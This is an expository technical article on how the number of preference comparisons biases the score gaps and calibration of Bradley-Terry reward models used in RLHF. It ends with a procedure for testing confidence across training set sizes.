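# How Training Set Size Biases Learned Reward Functions in Preference Learning

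## Learning a reward function from comparisons, and what bias means

A reward model is a program, usually a language model with one extra output layer, that gives each response to a prompt a numerical score. Developers train it on comparisons, each consisting of a prompt, two responses and a label recording which response a person or another AI system preferred. They then use the scores in place of human judgment to train a chatbot, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Comparisons cost money, so every reward model learns from a limited number of them. Depending on that number, its scores can systematically imply too much or too little confidence about which response is preferred.

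Lambert explains in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, that developers use comparisons because people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. Labellers often respond on a graded scale. Some early projects used an eight-point scale, with a strong preference for one response at each end, but still reduced the answer to a binary signal for training. The strength of a preference therefore has to be inferred from how often people choose one kind of response over another. The chosen response may also be wrong, since labellers sometimes have to choose between two wrong answers.

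### The Bradley-Terry model and its loss

To get from binary labels to scores, developers need an assumption about how preferences arise. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, familiar from the ranking of sports teams. It gives each item a positive strength p and sets the probability that item i beats item j to p_i / (p_i + p_j), so an item of strength 3 beats an item of strength 1 three times in four. Writing each strength as e^r, Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of his course, arrives at the form that reward models use:

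P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r is the score and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The score gap, r(A) − r(B), equals the predicted log-odds that A wins, which is the logarithm of the ratio of A's chance of winning to its chance of losing.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, state assumptions that yield this formula. Each response has a fixed true utility, each annotator judges it with a personal bias, and the difference between the biases on two responses follows a standard logistic distribution. If that difference follows a Gaussian distribution instead, the result is Thurstone's older model, whose curve has a slightly different shape.

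Sun and colleagues also point out that reward modelling has few comparisons per competitor. On Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between the answers of two language models, 130 models shared more than 1.7 million comparisons, over 26,000 each on average. In reward modelling the competitors are individual responses, and a typical response is compared only once. That makes N/2 comparisons for N responses, far below the order of N log N needed to estimate N separate scores. A reward model can work with so few comparisons because it computes each score from features of the text, so what it learns from one pair carries over to others. If the score is a linear function of those features, fitting the model is a logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' features.

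Training searches for the network parameters that make the observed labels most probable. Taking the logarithm of each label's probability and flipping the sign gives the loss for one comparison:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Suppose a reward model gives scores of 2.0 and 0.8 to two responses, A and B, to the same prompt. The gap is 1.2, so the predicted probability that a labeller prefers A is 1/(1 + e^(−1.2)), or 0.769. The loss is the negative natural log of the probability the model gave to the labeller's choice, so it is 0.263 if the labeller preferred A and 1.463 if the labeller preferred B. Training on a preference for A raises the gap, with a gradient of size 0.231, which is the probability the model gave to B. Training on a preference for B lowers the gap, with a gradient of size 0.769. The two gradients cancel on average when labellers prefer A 76.9% of the time.

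If the only vote on a pair is for A, no opposing vote offsets it, so fitting that vote always favours a larger gap between the rewards for A and B. Only other pairs that share A's and B's features, and any limits the developer puts on training, restrain the gap. One such limit, Lambert notes, is that developers typically pass over the data only once to avoid overfitting.

### What the comparisons leave undetermined

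Adding 100 to both scores leaves the gap at 1.2. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proves that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt changes no preference probability. It also proves that the same policy (the chatbot under training) remains optimal under the usual RLHF objective. A score of 2.0 on its own is therefore not a probability. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) concludes that uses such as safety gating need an additional calibration step before they can treat scores as confidence.

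Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, proves that if a set of scores for one prompt reproduces the preference probabilities on a connected set of responses, it is unique up to that additive offset. The comparisons therefore determine the scale of the scores. Doubling every score would keep the ranking of A and B but raise the predicted probability from 0.769 to 0.917.

Whether a wrong scale does harm depends on how the reward model is used. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to put responses in the right order, since any increasing transformation of the true reward picks out the same best response. This is true for best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses to a prompt and keeps the highest-scoring one. But reinforcement learning usually maximizes the average score minus β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting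 point. Doubling all the gaps between scores has the same effect as halving β, so an over-confident reward model effectively weakens the penalty for moving away from that starting point.

Reward scores also help to choose data. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing methods that estimate the uncertainty of reward scores, lists work that uses this uncertainty to decide which comparisons to collect and which samples to filter out. If the scale of the scores is wrong, a fixed cut-off on the gap between two scores can select the wrong data. Lambert describes another method, in which developers generate several responses to each of many prompts and fine-tune on the best. The undetermined offset does not affect which response scores highest for each prompt, but it can affect which responses score highest overall, because labellers never compared responses to different prompts.

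### Confidence and calibration

A reward model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, among all pairs to which it assigns a probability of 0.769, the first response should win 76.9% of the time. The model is over-confident if its predictions are further from 50% than the observed frequencies are, and under-confident if they are closer to 50%. Suppose the first response wins only 65% of the time among pairs like A and B. The log-odds of 65% are 0.62, so the reward gap of 1.2 is about twice what it should be.

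The calibration slope summarizes this in one number for the whole model. It is the factor a for which σ(a × gap) best fits the labels of held-out comparisons, which the model did not train on. In the example, a is 0.52. A slope below 1 means the model is over-confident, and a slope above 1 means it is under-confident. The statistician David Cox proposed the method in 1958, and *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* gives its general form, which also has an intercept. Comparisons don't need the intercept, because swapping the two responses reverses both the gap and the label.

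Medical statisticians routinely use the slope as a sign of overfitting. *Validation of prognostic models predicting mortality or ICU admission* reports slopes of 0.85, 0.79, 0.55 and 0.37 for four COVID-19 risk models on new patients. A slope of 0.37 means the predicted log-odds are almost three times too spread out.

Another common measure, the expected calibration error, sorts predictions into bins and averages the absolute difference between predicted and observed frequency. It is less useful here because the absolute value discards the direction of the error. An uninformative model can also get a perfect score. *RewardUQ* computes the measure on a test set that contains every pair in both orders, so a model that predicts one half for every pair has zero error.

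### Three quantities that can be biased

In statistics, bias is a property of a procedure. Zuev's lecture notes *Statistical Inference* (2016) define it as the average of an estimate minus the true value. The average is over many repetitions of collecting a fresh set of n comparisons, training again, and recording the estimate. The error of any one reward model combines this bias with random variation from its particular training set.

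Bias and over-confidence are different, and one can occur without the other. Bias is the average error over training sets for a given true gap, whereas calibration depends on how often an event happens when the model gives it a particular probability. For example, if many pairs of responses are equally good, every true gap is 0. If a training procedure gives each pair a gap of +1 or −1 at random, the learned gaps are correct on average and therefore unbiased. But when the model predicts that a response will be preferred with probability 0.73, it is preferred only half the time, so the model is over-confident, with a calibration slope of 0.

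Each of three quantities can be biased when another is not, so they need separate treatment: the size of a score gap, the probability computed from it, and the estimated value of a response or policy chosen for its high score. The direction of the bias in fitted gaps depends on the model and how developers train it. The other two quantities can be biased even if every gap is right on average.

The probability is a plug-in estimate: it comes from putting a fitted quantity into a formula as if it were the true one. Let θ be the true value, θ̂ the noisy estimate and f the formula. Near θ, any smooth f is approximately

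f(θ̂) ≈ f(θ) + f′(θ)(θ̂ − θ) + ½ f″(θ)(θ̂ − θ)²

Now average over training sets. If the noise averages to zero, the middle term vanishes. The last term does not, because a square is never negative, and its average is the variance of θ̂. What remains is

bias of f(θ̂) ≈ ½ × f″(θ) × variance of θ̂

that is, half the curvature times the variance. For a straight line the curvature is zero and so is the bias. Where the curve bends downward, high and low errors fail to cancel and the plug-in estimate comes out too low on average.

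Zuev's standard example is the plug-in estimate of a variance, which is too small by σ²/n on average, where σ² is the true variance and n is the number of observations. The formula gives the same answer. A variance is the average square minus m², where m is the average, and −m² has curvature −2. The sample average has variance σ²/n, so the bias is half of −2 times σ²/n, which is −σ²/n.

For the pair A and B, suppose the true gap is 1.2, and that half of all training sets give a fitted gap of 0.2 and half give 2.2. The fitted gap is then unbiased, with variance 1. The corresponding probabilities are 0.550 and 0.900, which average 0.725, while the true value is 0.769. The curvature of the logistic function at 1.2 is −0.096, so the formula gives a bias of −0.048. The actual bias is −0.044, which is close given how large the noise is.

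Jiao, Han and Weissman (2017), in *Bias Correction with Jackknife, Bootstrap, and Taylor Series*, study the case where the estimate is a frequency in n yes-or-no observations. Its variance is p(1 − p)/n, so the leading part of the bias shrinks like 1/n, while the random scatter shrinks only like 1/√n. Quadrupling the data cuts that part of the bias to a quarter but the scatter only to half. As n grows, bias soon becomes the smaller problem for a single pair, but it can matter more over thousands of pairs, because independent scatter averages out and a bias in one direction does not. They also show that the expansion fails for the function p ln(1/p), which is used to compute the entropy of a prediction. The second term of its bias contains 1/p and grows without limit as p approaches zero. Approximating the bias as half the curvature times the variance is therefore safe only where the noise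 is small compared with the distance over which the curve bends.

Choosing the highest score is also a plug-in step. Suppose responses C and D are equally good, and each score is independently 1 too high or 1 too low with equal chance. Three of the four combinations contain a score that is 1 too high, so the winning score is half a point too high on average, even though neither score is biased before the choice. The maximum function has a kink instead of a smooth bend, so the formula does not give the size of this bias, but the bias is upward, as with any upward-bending function. Optimizing a policy against the scores repeats this choice on a much larger scale and can lead to over-optimization, where the score keeps rising after true quality has stopped improving.

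### Errors that more comparisons would not remove

All of the above concerns what happens because the training set is finite. To separate it from other errors, it helps to split the bias of a gap in two:

average fitted gap − true gap = (average fitted gap − limiting gap) + (limiting gap − true gap)

The limiting gap is the gap the same procedure would produce with unlimited comparisons of the same kind. Only the first bracket depends on the number of comparisons. The second contains the error due to the labellers' prejudices and any mistake in the preference model.

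Lambert lists well-known labeller biases towards long answers, certain formatting, flattery, and responses that merely begin well. Xing's analysis explains why a reward model can fit the labels well without revealing these biases. In Xing's model, the log-odds of a label equal a default tendency plus the true difference in value multiplied by the labeller's attention. If the default tendency is a consistent preference for some format, the Bradley-Terry model can fit it perfectly by treating it as quality. Attention causes a different problem, because labellers may split evenly either when two responses are equally good or when one contains a serious mistake they cannot see. The Bradley-Terry model assigns a gap of zero in both cases, and more labels would only make that estimate more precise.

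Uneven attention can even reverse a ranking. In an example from Xing, three responses have true values 2, 1 and 0. Labellers slightly favour the best response over each of the others, but favour the second over the third five times as strongly in log-odds, because that difference is easy to see. Most labellers therefore prefer the better response in every pair. But no single set of scores can match all three margins, and the Bradley-Terry fit ranks the second response first, even with unlimited votes spread equally over the three pairs. Xing also finds cyclic inconsistencies of this kind in Chatbot Arena votes, beyond what sampling noise would explain.

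*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) shows that even with infinite data, the fitted reward depends on which policy generated the responses, because each response's score depends on the responses it was compared with. "More data of the same kind" must therefore mean responses from the same source as well as labels from the same people.

Checking a reward model against held-out labels reveals only some of this bias. It would reveal the fault in Xing's example, because the model predicts that the second response beats the first and most voters disagree. A bias shared by the training and test labellers is harder to detect. If the people who label the test set like long answers as much as those who labelled the training set, a reward model that overrates length can have a calibration slope of exactly 1.

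## Which direction of bias statistical theory predicts

Maximum likelihood, which minimizes the Bradley-Terry loss without a penalty term, makes score gaps too large on average when the training set is finite. Bounding the scores, penalizing the weights and training briefly all shrink the gaps, sometimes too much. Most of these effects already appear with a single pair of responses.

### Two responses compared k times

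Suppose labellers compare responses A and B k times and prefer A with probability p each time. If the model can give each response any score, the loss is lowest when the predicted probability that A wins equals p̂, the fraction of comparisons A won. The fitted gap between their scores is then ln(p̂/(1 − p̂)), while the true gap is ln(p/(1 − p)).

The bias is roughly half the curvature of this function times the variance of p̂. The log-odds has slope 1/(p(1 − p)) and curvature (2p − 1)/(p²(1 − p)²), and the variance of p̂ is p(1 − p)/k. Multiplying gives

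bias of the fitted gap ≈ (2p − 1) / (2kp(1 − p))

*Location-adjusted Wald statistics for scalar parameters* (2017) gives the same expression in terms of the log-odds. *A Potential Tale of Two by Two Tables from Completely Randomized Experiments* (2015) uses the same expansion to correct odds ratios in randomized trials.

The bias is positive when A is the better response and negative when B is, so it pushes the estimated gap away from zero. At p = 0.7, the true gap is 0.847 and the bias is 0.952/k. The bias is about 0.095 with ten comparisons, or 11% of the true gap, and about 0.010 with a hundred.

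The predicted probability has no such bias, because it is p̂, which is right on average. Kosmidis (2013) stresses in *Bias in parametric estimation* that bias always depends on the parameterization.

The formula fails when one response is likely to win every time. If response A wins all k comparisons, a larger gap always fits better, so the best-fitting gap is infinite. At p = 0.7, one response wins every time in 2.8% of sets of ten comparisons, in 17% of sets of five, and always when there is only one comparison. The fitted gap therefore has no finite average. If the one-sided sets are left out, the average gap for ten comparisons at p = 0.7 is 0.897, a bias of 0.050, which is about half of what the formula predicts.

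An old correction for this bias, which *Location-adjusted Wald statistics for scalar parameters* credits to Haldane (1955) and Anscombe (1956), adds half a win to each side before taking the log-odds. Ten wins out of ten then give a gap of ln(10.5/0.5), or 3.04. At p = 0.7 and k = 10, the average becomes 0.850, almost exactly the true gap. But with one comparison, the usual number in preference data, the adjusted gap is 1.10 in favour of the winner whatever the true gap, and the average at p = 0.7 is 0.44, about half the true gap.

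### Separable data

Kosmidis and Firth (2018), in *Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models*, give an example of an infinite estimate that is easy to miss. They fitted a Bradley-Terry model to 262 basketball games. The Philadelphia 76ers had lost all 17 of their games, so the maximum likelihood estimate of their strength is minus infinity. The standard routine in the statistical language R stopped at −19.24 and printed that value as the estimate, with a standard error of 844.97 and no warning.

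When the score is a weighted sum of features, the estimate is infinite if the data are separable, meaning some set of weights ranks every training pair as the labeller did. Doubling those weights doubles every gap and lowers the loss on every comparison, so no finite weights are best. Part of the estimate is also infinite if some weights get no pair wrong but leave some pairs tied, as in the basketball data.

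If A wins every comparison with B, gradient descent keeps widening the gap between their learned rewards and never settles. Suppose the gap z starts at zero, and let t be the step size times the number of steps. For small steps, z grows at the rate 1/(1 + e^z), which gives z + e^z = t + 1. The gap is 2.18 at t = 10, 4.57 at t = 100 and 6.90 at t = 1,000, and the predicted probability that A wins rises from 0.90 to 0.99 to 0.999. The labels are the same throughout, so the size of the gap depends on how long the developer trained and does not measure how strongly people prefer A.

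### Many parameters at once

In logistic regression, maximum likelihood can overestimate the size of effects even in large samples, where textbooks describe it as nearly unbiased, and even when the data meet the common rule of thumb of five or ten observations per parameter. *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression* (Sur and Candès, 2018) demonstrates this with a simulation of 4,000 observations and 800 independent Gaussian features, in which the true coefficients were scaled so that the log-odds had a variance of 5. Plotted against the true coefficients, the fitted ones scattered around a line with slope 1.499, so the estimated effects were about 50% too large on average.

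The fitted coefficients were also noisier than textbook formulas predict. In a version where half of the true coefficients were zero, the estimates of the zero coefficients had a standard deviation of about 4.75, compared with the predicted 2.66.

Sur and Candès derive the slope from a system of three equations whose only inputs are the ratio of parameters to observations and the variance of the true log-odds. The slope rises with both inputs and approaches 1 as the ratio goes to zero. At a ratio of 0.1 and the same variance of 5, the predicted slope is 1.168. They checked this with 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 observations, increasing the number of features in proportion, and measured slopes of 1.170, 1.169 and 1.168. So more data does not reduce the inflation if the number of parameters grows at the same rate.

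The equations have a solution only when the data are not separable. If the features carry no information about the labels, large datasets become separable once the number of parameters exceeds half the number of observations. Stronger preferences lower that threshold. *Finite sample rates for logistic regression with small noise or few samples* (Kuchelmeister and van de Geer, 2023) reaches a related conclusion for finite samples. With p parameters and n observations, it guarantees the size of the coefficients only if the noise in the labels, relative to the signal, exceeds roughly (p log n)/n. Below that level, it still proves that the direction of the coefficients is accurate, but gives only a lower bound on their size. A reward model trained on nearly unanimous labels can therefore rank responses well even though the scale of its rewards is unreliable.

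Medical statisticians see the same inflation in models with few parameters. *Bias in odds ratios by logistic regression modelling and sample size* simulated a coefficient with a true value of 2 and found that its average estimate followed 2.01 + 23.9/n, where n is the number of patients. With 100 patients, that would be an overestimate of about 12%. The average estimate of a negative coefficient was likewise too far below zero. *No rationale for 1 variable per 10 events criterion* reports some inflation even with 150 events (cases of the outcome) per variable.

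*Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates* (2025) studies a model that has a separate strength for each competitor and weights on shared features. When the number of competitors is allowed to grow, the estimated feature weights have a bias term, but the estimated strengths do not. Reward models compute everything from features, so the result for feature weights is the relevant one for them.

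### Why logistic regression is over-confident

Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) study calibration rather than the coefficients that Sur and Candès study. In *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, they prove that logistic regression is over-confident at every predicted probability between 0.5 and 1. With d parameters and n observations, the predicted probability exceeds the true frequency by about C × d/n, where C is positive and depends on the predicted probability. If the model predicts 0.9, the true frequency is lower than 0.9, and doubling n with d fixed roughly halves the gap.

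The theorem has several assumptions:

- The features are independent standard Gaussian variables.
- The labels come from a logistic model with a linear score, so the fitted model has the right form.
- The developer minimizes the loss exactly, with no penalty.
- Both d and n go to infinity, at a fixed ratio d/n below some small constant.

The last assumption determines the sign. In the classical theory, d stays fixed while n grows, and the calibration error is random, of order 1/√n, and equally likely to be positive or negative. Ignoring constants, d/n is larger than 1/√n once d exceeds √n, which is about 100 parameters for 10,000 comparisons.

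Two effects cause the over-confidence. First, the fitted weight vector is too long and points in a slightly wrong direction, so the true log-odds are on average smaller than the fitted score. Second, the true log-odds vary among pairs with the same fitted score. The logistic curve bends downward for positive gaps, so averaging over this variation further lowers how often the higher-scored option is preferred.

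If the curve bent upward instead, the variation would raise the frequency. Bai and colleagues use this to build an under-confident classifier. They replace the logistic function with a curve close to ½ + (z − sin z)/(4π), which bends upward for small positive z, and fit it with a matching loss. In their simulation, the classifier is under-confident only for predictions between 0.50 and 0.51. Under-confidence cannot hold everywhere, because any rising curve that levels off at 1 has to bend downward somewhere. The example shows that not all classifiers are over-confident, but it has little bearing on Bradley-Terry reward models, which use the logistic curve.

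In simulations with 100 parameters and between 400 and 10,000 observations, logistic regression was over-confident at every sample size, by about as much as the theory predicts. It was also over-confident when trained on 25,000 real photographs with 3,072 features each, where neither the features nor the labels follow the assumed model.

### A bound on the scores reverses the direction

Wang, Shah and Ravi (2019), in *Stretching the Effectiveness of MLE from Accuracy to Bias for Pairwise Comparisons*, found the opposite bias in the Bradley-Terry model itself. They simulated 25 items with true scores evenly spaced from −1 to 1 and compared every pair five times. They then estimated the scores by maximum likelihood and, as is common in theoretical work, restricted the estimates to the same range. Averaged over 5,000 repetitions, the estimates were too low for the highest-scoring items and too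 high for the lowest-scoring ones.

The upper bound of 1 on scores causes the downward bias. Suppose an item's true score is exactly 1. Noise would push the estimate above 1 about half the time, but the bound cuts those estimates back to 1. Estimates below 1 are left unchanged, so the average is too low by about 0.4s, where s is the standard deviation of the noise. The upward bias from the curvature of the log-odds is proportional to s², so the downward bias is larger when s is small.

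With d items and k comparisons per pair, s is of order 1/√(dk). Wang and colleagues prove that the worst bias of the bounded estimator is at least of that order, and that letting the estimated scores span a slightly wider range than the true scores reduces it to about 1/(dk), apart from a logarithmic factor. A full round of comparisons has n = kd(d − 1)/2 results, so 1/(dk) is about half of d/n. The remaining bias is therefore of the same order as the over-confidence that Bai and colleagues found.

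For the pair with p = 0.7 and ten comparisons, the true gap is 0.847. If the developer limits the fitted gap to between −0.847 and 0.847, its average is 0.608, a bias of −0.24. If the limit is twice as wide, the average is 0.859 and the bias is +0.01, because the effects of the limit and the curvature nearly cancel.

The results of Wang and colleagues and of Sur and Candès are therefore consistent. Sur and Candès set no bound and keep the number of observations per parameter fixed as the problem grows. Wang and colleagues bound the estimated scores exactly at the true extremes and have 1,500 comparisons for 25 items, or 60 per item. For a reward model, the bound matters only if some true scores lie close to it.

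### Weight penalties and early stopping

Developers rarely minimize the Bradley-Terry loss with nothing added. A common addition is a weight penalty, a term proportional to the sum of the squared weights. For a single pair, the equivalent is to add (c/2)z² to the total loss, where z is the gap and c sets the strength of the penalty. Setting the derivative to zero gives

k(p̂ − σ(z)) = cz

so the predicted probability σ(z) is closer to one half than the observed fraction p̂. With c = 1, seven wins out of ten give a gap of 0.58 instead of 0.847, and ten wins out of ten give 1.63 instead of infinity. Seventy wins out of a hundred give 0.81, since the data now outweigh the penalty.

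For large k, this shrinkage combines with the upward bias of maximum likelihood to give

bias ≈ [(2p − 1)/2 − c × true gap] / (kp(1 − p))

Both terms fall as 1/k, so the number of comparisons affects only the size of the bias, and its direction depends on c. For small gaps, 2p − 1 is about half the true gap, so the two terms cancel when c is about 1/4. The estimated gaps are too small if the penalty is stronger than this and too large if it is weaker.

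This holds only if c stays fixed as the data grow. If the developer averages the loss over the comparisons and adds a penalty of fixed strength λ, then c equals λk and the equation becomes p̂ − σ(z) = λz. With λ = 0.1, a pair that A wins 70% of the time gets a gap of 0.58 whether there are ten comparisons or ten million. Collecting more comparisons therefore does not remove the shrinkage from the limiting gap.

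A penalty can also be understood as invented data. *Conjugate priors and bias reduction for logistic regression models* (2022) shows that one kind of penalty is equivalent to replacing the labels with adjusted counts and then fitting as usual, much like adding half a win to each side. Kosmidis and Firth analyse another penalty, based on the Jeffreys prior, a standard choice in Bayesian statistics, and prove that it always gives finite estimates and pulls the predicted probabilities as a group towards one half. For a single pair, this penalty is the same as adding half a win to each side.

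Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2022), in *Theoretical characterization of uncertainty in high-dimensional linear classification*, calculate the effect for many parameters and find that increasing the penalty turns an over-confident classifier into an under-confident one. In most of their settings, choosing the penalty to minimize loss on held-out data gives much less over-confidence than choosing it to minimize classification errors, and with few observations it gives mild under-confidence. With many observations and noisy labels, this comparison reverses. The two choices give almost the same test error, so a developer who looks only at accuracy would not notice the difference in confidence.

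*Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) splits the loss of a penalized logistic regression into calibration error and refinement error, and tracks both as the penalty varies. Refinement error is the loss that would remain after perfect recalibration. Minimizing the sum of the two doesn't necessarily minimize either one, so a model with low held-out loss can still have the wrong scale.

Stopping early has a similar effect to a penalty, because training starts from small gaps and enlarges them. Suppose A wins 70% of its comparisons with B, and training starts from a gap of zero. If t is again the step size times the number of steps, but now with the average loss, the gap is 0.18 at t = 1, 0.51 at t = 4 and 0.76 at t = 10, and it approaches 0.847 as training continues. Stopping at t = 4 therefore gives an under-confident model even when the data are perfectly representative.

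This matters for reward models because developers usually pass over the data only once. With a fixed batch size and step size, halving the number of comparisons then halves the number of updates. A small training set therefore leaves the gaps small because training ends sooner, but it would make them large if the developer trained to the minimum of the loss.

### Unbiased scores can still be over-confident

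Suppose a developer removes all bias, so that each fitted gap equals the true gap plus an independent error that averages zero. Let the true gaps across pairs follow a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the errors be Gaussian with variance 0.25. The fitted gaps then have variance 1.25. Among pairs with the same fitted gap, the average true gap is

fitted gap × 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.8 × fitted gap

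A fitted gap of 2 corresponds to an average true gap of 1.6. Large fitted gaps are more often overestimates of moderate true gaps than underestimates of very large ones, because moderate true gaps are more common. At a fitted gap of 2, the model predicts that the first response wins 88% of the time, but the response actually wins about 82% of the time.

To calibrate the scores, the developer would have to multiply them by 0.8, or slightly less because the logistic curve bends. The new scores would be biased, since a pair with a true gap of 2 would get 1.6 on average. As long as the fitted gaps contain noise, no rescaling can make them both unbiased and calibrated. Multiplying by 0.9, for example, makes the gaps too small on average for any given true gap and still leaves the predictions over-confident. Wang and colleagues make the related point that their own result, in which items with high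 true scores are underestimated, is the reverse of regression to the mean, where items with high observed scores turn out to be worse than they look.

The difference is large in the simulation by Sur and Candès. *SLOE* (Yadlowsky, Yun and colleagues, 2021) describes the variance of the fitted log-odds on new data as the sum of an inflated signal and noise. With the numbers above, the signal part is 1.499² × 5, or 11.2, and the noise part is 0.2 × 4.744², or 4.5. The total is 15.7, while the true log-odds have variance 5. Among new cases where this model predicts 0.90, the true frequency is about 0.69. Dividing all coefficients by 1.499 removes the bias, but the true frequency among cases then predicted at 0.90 is still only about 0.78, so more than half of the over-confidence at that level remains.

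The bias affects rankings much less. In a simulation of the same size, Yadlowsky and colleagues found an over-confident calibration curve but a classification accuracy of 0.70, compared with a best possible 0.77.

Calibrated predictions are possible at any sample size if the developer accepts biased gaps. Clarté and colleagues prove that a Bayesian classifier, which averages its predictions over all possible weights in proportion to their probability given the data, is calibrated however few observations it has. With very little data, it predicts close to one half for almost every case, which is right given what it could have learned. But this method requires the noise level and the distribution of the true weights, which developers of reward models don't know.

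### What determines the direction, and what does not carry over to neural networks

The table lists the conditions that push confidence up or down, with the effect of more comparisons on each. Several can apply at once.

| Condition | Push | Effect of more comparisons | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty, many parameters per comparison | Over-confident | Fades as d/n falls | Sur and Candès; Bai and colleagues |
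| Separable data, long training | Over-confident, without limit | Ends once no weights fit every label | Kosmidis and Firth |
| Independent noise in unbiased gaps | Over-confident | Fades as the noise falls | Calculation above |
| Bound close to the true extremes | Extreme scores too small | Fades as 1/√(dk) | Wang and colleagues |
| Strong penalty, fixed in total | Under-confident | Fades | Calculation above |
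| Strong penalty added to an average loss | Under-confident | Remains | Calculation above |
| Few training steps | Under-confident | Fades if more data means more steps | Calculation above |
| Labels that do not follow the logistic curve | Either | Remains | Clarté and colleagues |

In Clarté and colleagues' example for the last row, the labels follow the slightly different Gaussian curve. At a predicted probability of 0.75, the error levels off at 0.0011 instead of going to zero. That is negligible, but a worse mismatch between model and labellers could leave a larger error.

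The mechanisms in the table should also apply to neural networks, but the formulas do not. The closest case is a reward model in which the developer trains only the last layer and freezes the rest. That layer might have 4,096 weights, which is typical for a language model with about eight billion parameters. With 40,960 comparisons, the ratio of weights to comparisons is 0.1, and the theory of Sur and Candès would predict gaps inflated by 17% if the features were Gaussian and the true log-odds had variance 5. Sur and Candès found the same inflation at a ratio of 0.2 with independent features that took only the values 0, 1 and 2, so the Gaussian assumption is not critical by itself. However, a language model's features are correlated, and the comparisons are not independent because many share a prompt or a response.

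If the developer fine-tunes the whole network, there are about 200,000 parameters per comparison. Taken literally, the theory then implies only that the data are separable and the best-fitting gaps are infinite. In practice, a single pass over the data ends long before the gaps diverge. Pretraining also gives the network features that already separate many good answers from bad ones, so the number of parameters greatly overstates how much the network has to learn from comparisons. No single number can replace d in the formulas. Fine-tuning also changes the features, which every result above except the single-pair calculations treats as fixed. Bai and colleagues leave the calibration of nonlinear models an open question.

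A trained reward model can be far too confident on new data. *Empirical Bayes Rebiasing* (2026) reports that the probabilities from Skywork-Reward-V2, a published reward model, had a mean squared error of 0.337 on votes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). Always predicting one half would give 0.25. That figure comes from one finished model, so it does not show how the error depends on the number of training comparisons. Theory does not give a clear prediction either, because a larger training set reduces the noise that causes over-confidence but, in a single pass, also means longer training, which enlarges the gaps between rewards.

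## How to test whether confidence changes with training set size

To find out whether more comparisons make a particular reward model more or less confident, a developer can run a size sweep, which means training the same model on training sets of several sizes and testing every version on the same held-out comparisons. The steps are:

1. Set aside a test set whose prompts occur nowhere in the training data.
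2. Put the remaining prompts in random order and take nested subsets from the front, doubling the size each time, for example from 2,000 comparisons to 32,000.
3. Train a reward model on each subset, with the same starting model and settings.
4. Repeat this with several random orders and, for each order, several seeds, which fix the random choices in training.
5. Compute accuracy, log-loss, calibration slope, and average confidence minus accuracy for each model on the test set.
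6. Plot each of these against the number of comparisons, with intervals.
7. Retrain on some of the smaller subsets with as many updates as the largest one gets.

Log-loss is the average Bradley-Terry loss on the test pairs. A model's confidence on a pair is the probability it gives to the response it scores higher. Average confidence minus accuracy is positive for an over-confident model and negative for an under-confident one.

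In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, Khan and Misri (2026) followed most of this procedure with a text classifier instead of a reward model. They trained it on nested subsets of 143 to 2,818 examples and tested every version on the same 1,065 held-out items.

### Choosing the test set

The developer should first split the data by prompt. If pairs from one prompt land in both the training and test sets, the model may already have seen one of the test responses, and memorization will look like well-founded confidence. Near-duplicate prompts cause the same problem. Khan and Misri removed only the test texts that exactly matched a text in the training pool.

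The test set also has to be large enough to detect the change in accuracy from one training set size to the next. In *WebGPT* (2021), an early project on answering questions with a web browser, doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.8%. If two models disagree on 10% of test pairs, a difference of 1.8 percentage points is twice its standard error with about 1,200 independent pairs. A developer needs about 2,400 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

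### Drawing the subsets

Nested subsets make the curve easier to interpret, because each model is trained on all the comparisons from the next smaller subset plus some new ones. But an unusual group of prompts near the front of the order affects every size, so one order is not enough. When Khan and Misri trained twice on 20% of their data, the two accuracies differed by 2.3 points, almost as much as the 2.9 points they gained by training on 35%.

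Subsets drawn from different orders also overlap more as they grow. When each subset is half of the pool, the variance of a simple average across random subsets is only about half of what it would be across fresh samples of that size. At the full pool size, every subset contains the same comparisons, so the runs differ only in their seeds.

You can make smaller training sets by removing whole prompts or individual pairs. The choice matters when a dataset has many pairs per prompt. A labeller who ranks five responses to a prompt produces ten pairs, but these contain much less information than ten pairs from different prompts. Removing pairs at random keeps nearly all the prompts, so it imitates a project that labelled the same prompts less thoroughly. Removing whole prompts imitates a project that collected fewer prompts. This is usually more relevant, because developers use reward models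 on new prompts.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) grew the training set by adding whole prompts in a fixed order, with 300 comparisons for each. Their smallest training set, of 600 comparisons, therefore covers only two prompts. A model trained on 600 comparisons from 600 prompts could behave very differently, so a report of a sweep over training set size should give the number of prompts as well as the number of comparisons.

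Keeping the mix of topics constant also helps. Khan and Misri did this by taking the same fraction of every category and answer.

### Fixed passes or fixed updates

In single-pass training, fewer comparisons mean fewer updates. Aouad and colleagues trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons with 600 per update, so their smallest model received one update and their largest 500. They wanted to know how much reward a given amount of data can support. In a study of confidence, the same design would not show whether a trend came from the amount of data or the length of training. With a constant learning rate, as they used, one-pass runs cannot separate the two, because the model halfway through the largest run is the same model that half the data would have produced.

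The alternative is to give every subset the same number of updates by making more passes over the smaller ones. Khan and Misri did this as a check on their main sweep, where every model trained for four passes. Training on 143 examples for 54 passes instead of four raised the updates from 12 to 162. Accuracy rose by 1.9 points, which could be chance, but the expected calibration error rose from 6.7% to 20.6%. With 564 examples, the calibration error rose from 5.3% to 13.1%. The examples stayed the same in both cases, so the number of distinct comparisons cannot explain the change.

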